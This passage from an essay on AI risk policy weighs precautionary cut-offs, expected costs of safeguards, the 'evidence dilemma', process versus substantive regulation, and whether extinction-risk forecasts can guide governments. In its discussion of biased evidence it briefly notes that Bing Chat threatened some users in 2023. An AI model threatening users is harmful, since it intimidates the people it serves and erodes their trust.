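A stronger version of the principle would require precautions against any serious harm that we can't rule out. But we often can't rule out serious harm from the precautions either. OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks may interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that they may stop tasks unrelated to security. If the checks prevent a hospital's staff from finding a flaw in its computers, criminals may find it first.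 The stronger version would then require OpenAI both to use the checks and not to use them.

The cut-off rule can include such risks in the safeguard's cost. If the $10 million filter also had a 5% chance of causing a $100 million loss, its expected cost would be $15 million. If a dangerous model would cause a $200 million loss, the cut-off would rise from 5% to 7.5%.

These costs are easy to overlook. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued. It also objects that a common argument, that preparing too little for advanced AI would be worse than preparing too much, could justify almost any amount of spending if taken to extremes. *Dark Speculation* (2025) considers the case of a regulator who greatly overestimates a catastrophe. In the simple example, a regulator who thought the loss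 was 200 times the filter's cost, when it was really 20 times, would use a cut-off of 0.5% instead of 5%. Even at Boris's credence of 2.6%, the regulator would then insist on a filter that costs more than it is worth.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites work by Weitzman and other economists concluding that deep uncertainty about catastrophic outcomes justifies aggressive precaution, because the standard calculations break down. If nobody can say whether the worst outcome would cost a billion dollars or end civilisation, the average loss depends almost entirely on the cases people know least about. That is a good reason to pay for precautions that would reliably help in the worst cases, but we would still need to work out which precautions those are.

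It can also be hard to know which side of a cut-off a probability falls on. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises this problem for AI systems that might be able to suffer. It describes a version of the principle that requires fairly cheap precautions for any system whose probability of sentience is above a threshold, and objects that we can't apply it confidently if we don't know whether a system is above the threshold. This matters less than it seems when the uncertainty is small. With a cut-off of 5%, someone who can't decide between 4% and 6% expects to lose either $8 million or $12 million without the $10 million filter, so choosing wrongly costs her about $2 million on average. Much more is at stake for someone who can't decide between 1% and 30%.

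### Should governments wait for more evidence?

Governments face similar decisions about a whole industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to prepare, calls their problem the "evidence dilemma". AI is improving rapidly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may get stuck with measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

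One response is to ask for evidence-based policy. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said the state's approach must be based on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes this and several similar statements. One comes from an article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, who say that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt highly committal policies.

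Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is indispensable but argue that the evidence we have is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. Even a good safety record can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986. A shuttle with a one in ten chance of disaster on each flight would survive nine flights about 39% of the time, so Challenger's record was weak evidence that it was safe.

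They also compare recent remarks about AI with past remarks by defenders of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The resemblance is a reason to ask who gains from a delay. But by 1965 researchers already had strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, and nobody has comparable evidence for an AI catastrophe. A person can therefore reasonably ask for more evidence now without repeating the tobacco industry's mistake.

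The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues say that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt process rules now, because process rules produce evidence. Their 15 proposals include requiring developers to register their most advanced models, commission independent risk assessments, and report serious incidents.

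Without such rules, companies have some reason not to write down what they know. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that if engineers report possible design faults by email, opposing lawyers may later use the emails in court.

Casper and colleagues answer the objection that their proposals would burden developers by arguing that process rules usually cost far less than substantive ones, and that the leading companies have already promised to carry out some of the more expensive proposals. This is a good answer for registration, where a rule that covers too many companies would at worst create some unnecessary paperwork, but it is weaker for thorough assessments. A large developer could easily afford something like the $1.9 million laboratory trial of novices, but a small one might not, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that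 compliance costs favour established companies. Governments could exempt developers that use less computing power, as some proposals do, although Casper and colleagues concede that computing power can be a poor guide to risk.

Another worry is that process rules will lead to bans later. Casper and colleagues answer that officials would then be acting on what they had learned, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy say they want.

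If both sides stopped using the phrase "evidence-based", they might find they agree about a lot. Bommasani and his co-authors ask for strong evidence only before highly committal policies, and Casper and colleagues allow that weak evidence can justify postponing such policies. The earlier article also supports a registry and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that it doesn't say what regulators should do about them. The two sides may still disagree about whether to make these measures compulsory now, and about how much evidence a costly restriction should require.

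The case for collecting evidence first also depends on whether the result could change what anyone does. Suppose Anna and Boris, whose estimates are still 15.6% and 2.6% with a cut-off of 5%, consider a new test that is independent of the old one. They agree that it has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. If the model passes, Anna's estimate falls to 1.9% and Boris's to 0.3%, so neither wants the filter. If it fails, their estimates rise to 77% and 32%, so both want it. They would agree on what to do after either result, even though a fail would leave their estimates 45 points apart. Anna should be willing to pay up to about $5 million for the result, and Boris up to about $4 million.

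If the new test had a sensitivity of only 30%, Anna's credence would still be 12% after a pass, so she would want the filter whatever the result and could fairly object to waiting for the test. Boris would still have a reason to run it, because a failure would raise his credence to about 14% and change his mind. It can therefore be reasonable for one of them to ask for more evidence even when waiting for it would waste the other's time.

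### Can governments rely on guesses about extinction?

All these calculations need a probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody can estimate the probability of human extinction from AI well enough for governments to use it. Insurers can study past car accidents, and astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. Forecasters of AI risk have no comparable past cases and no reliable theory, so they have to guess. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less.

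Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies using such forecasts. But they think a democratic state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants restrictions has to justify the forecasts behind them.

Forecasters' records may not show whom to trust about rare catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never says less than 1%. By a standard method of scoring, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the other is better. This is partly because the scores cover events of every likelihood, and the rare ones hardly affect the total. Someone who looked only at the less accurate forecaster's 1% predictions could catch the error much sooner. If those predictions were right, there would be only about a 5% chance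 that none of 300 unrelated events would happen. But nobody has 300 possible AI catastrophes to check, and a good record on other rare events might not carry over.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about how people use estimates of extinction risk. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and even a 0.01% chance amounts to 800,000. On either figure, it seems that governments should spend enormous sums to reduce the risk, and perhaps stop AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God however unlikely he is to exist, because the possible reward is infinite.

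A policy's value depends on how much it changes the risk, though, as well as on how large the risk is. If a ban is as likely to increase the risk, by moving the work to less careful developers, as to reduce it by the same amount, the number of lives at stake is no reason to support it. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development would probably make extinction more likely. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, asks how much more likely, and suggests that they have a model of the future too but haven't put numbers on it. They could reply that the direction of an effect is often easier to know than its size. We can be sure that seat belts save lives without knowing anyone's chance of a crash. But the effect of restricting AI is much less clear, so they would need to support their claim too.

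Hickman thinks numbers help people explain what they expect, even for events without precedent. In one of her examples, someone puts the risk from AI at one in a million. This person gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate of the risk from AI to one in a thousand if it happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already makes the risk at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. But the inconsistency supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have noticed it if the person had only called the risk "negligible".

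Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help on balance even if the risk were negligible. The first condition is sound, and the filter that Anna, Boris and Clara could all accept meets it. The second is much stricter, because it excludes precautions that are useful only if the danger is real. Better security for hospital computers would meet it, since criminals attack hospitals anyway. A filter that only stopped people from making pathogens would not, even if it cost a hundredth of the expected loss and both Anna and Boris put the danger above 1%.
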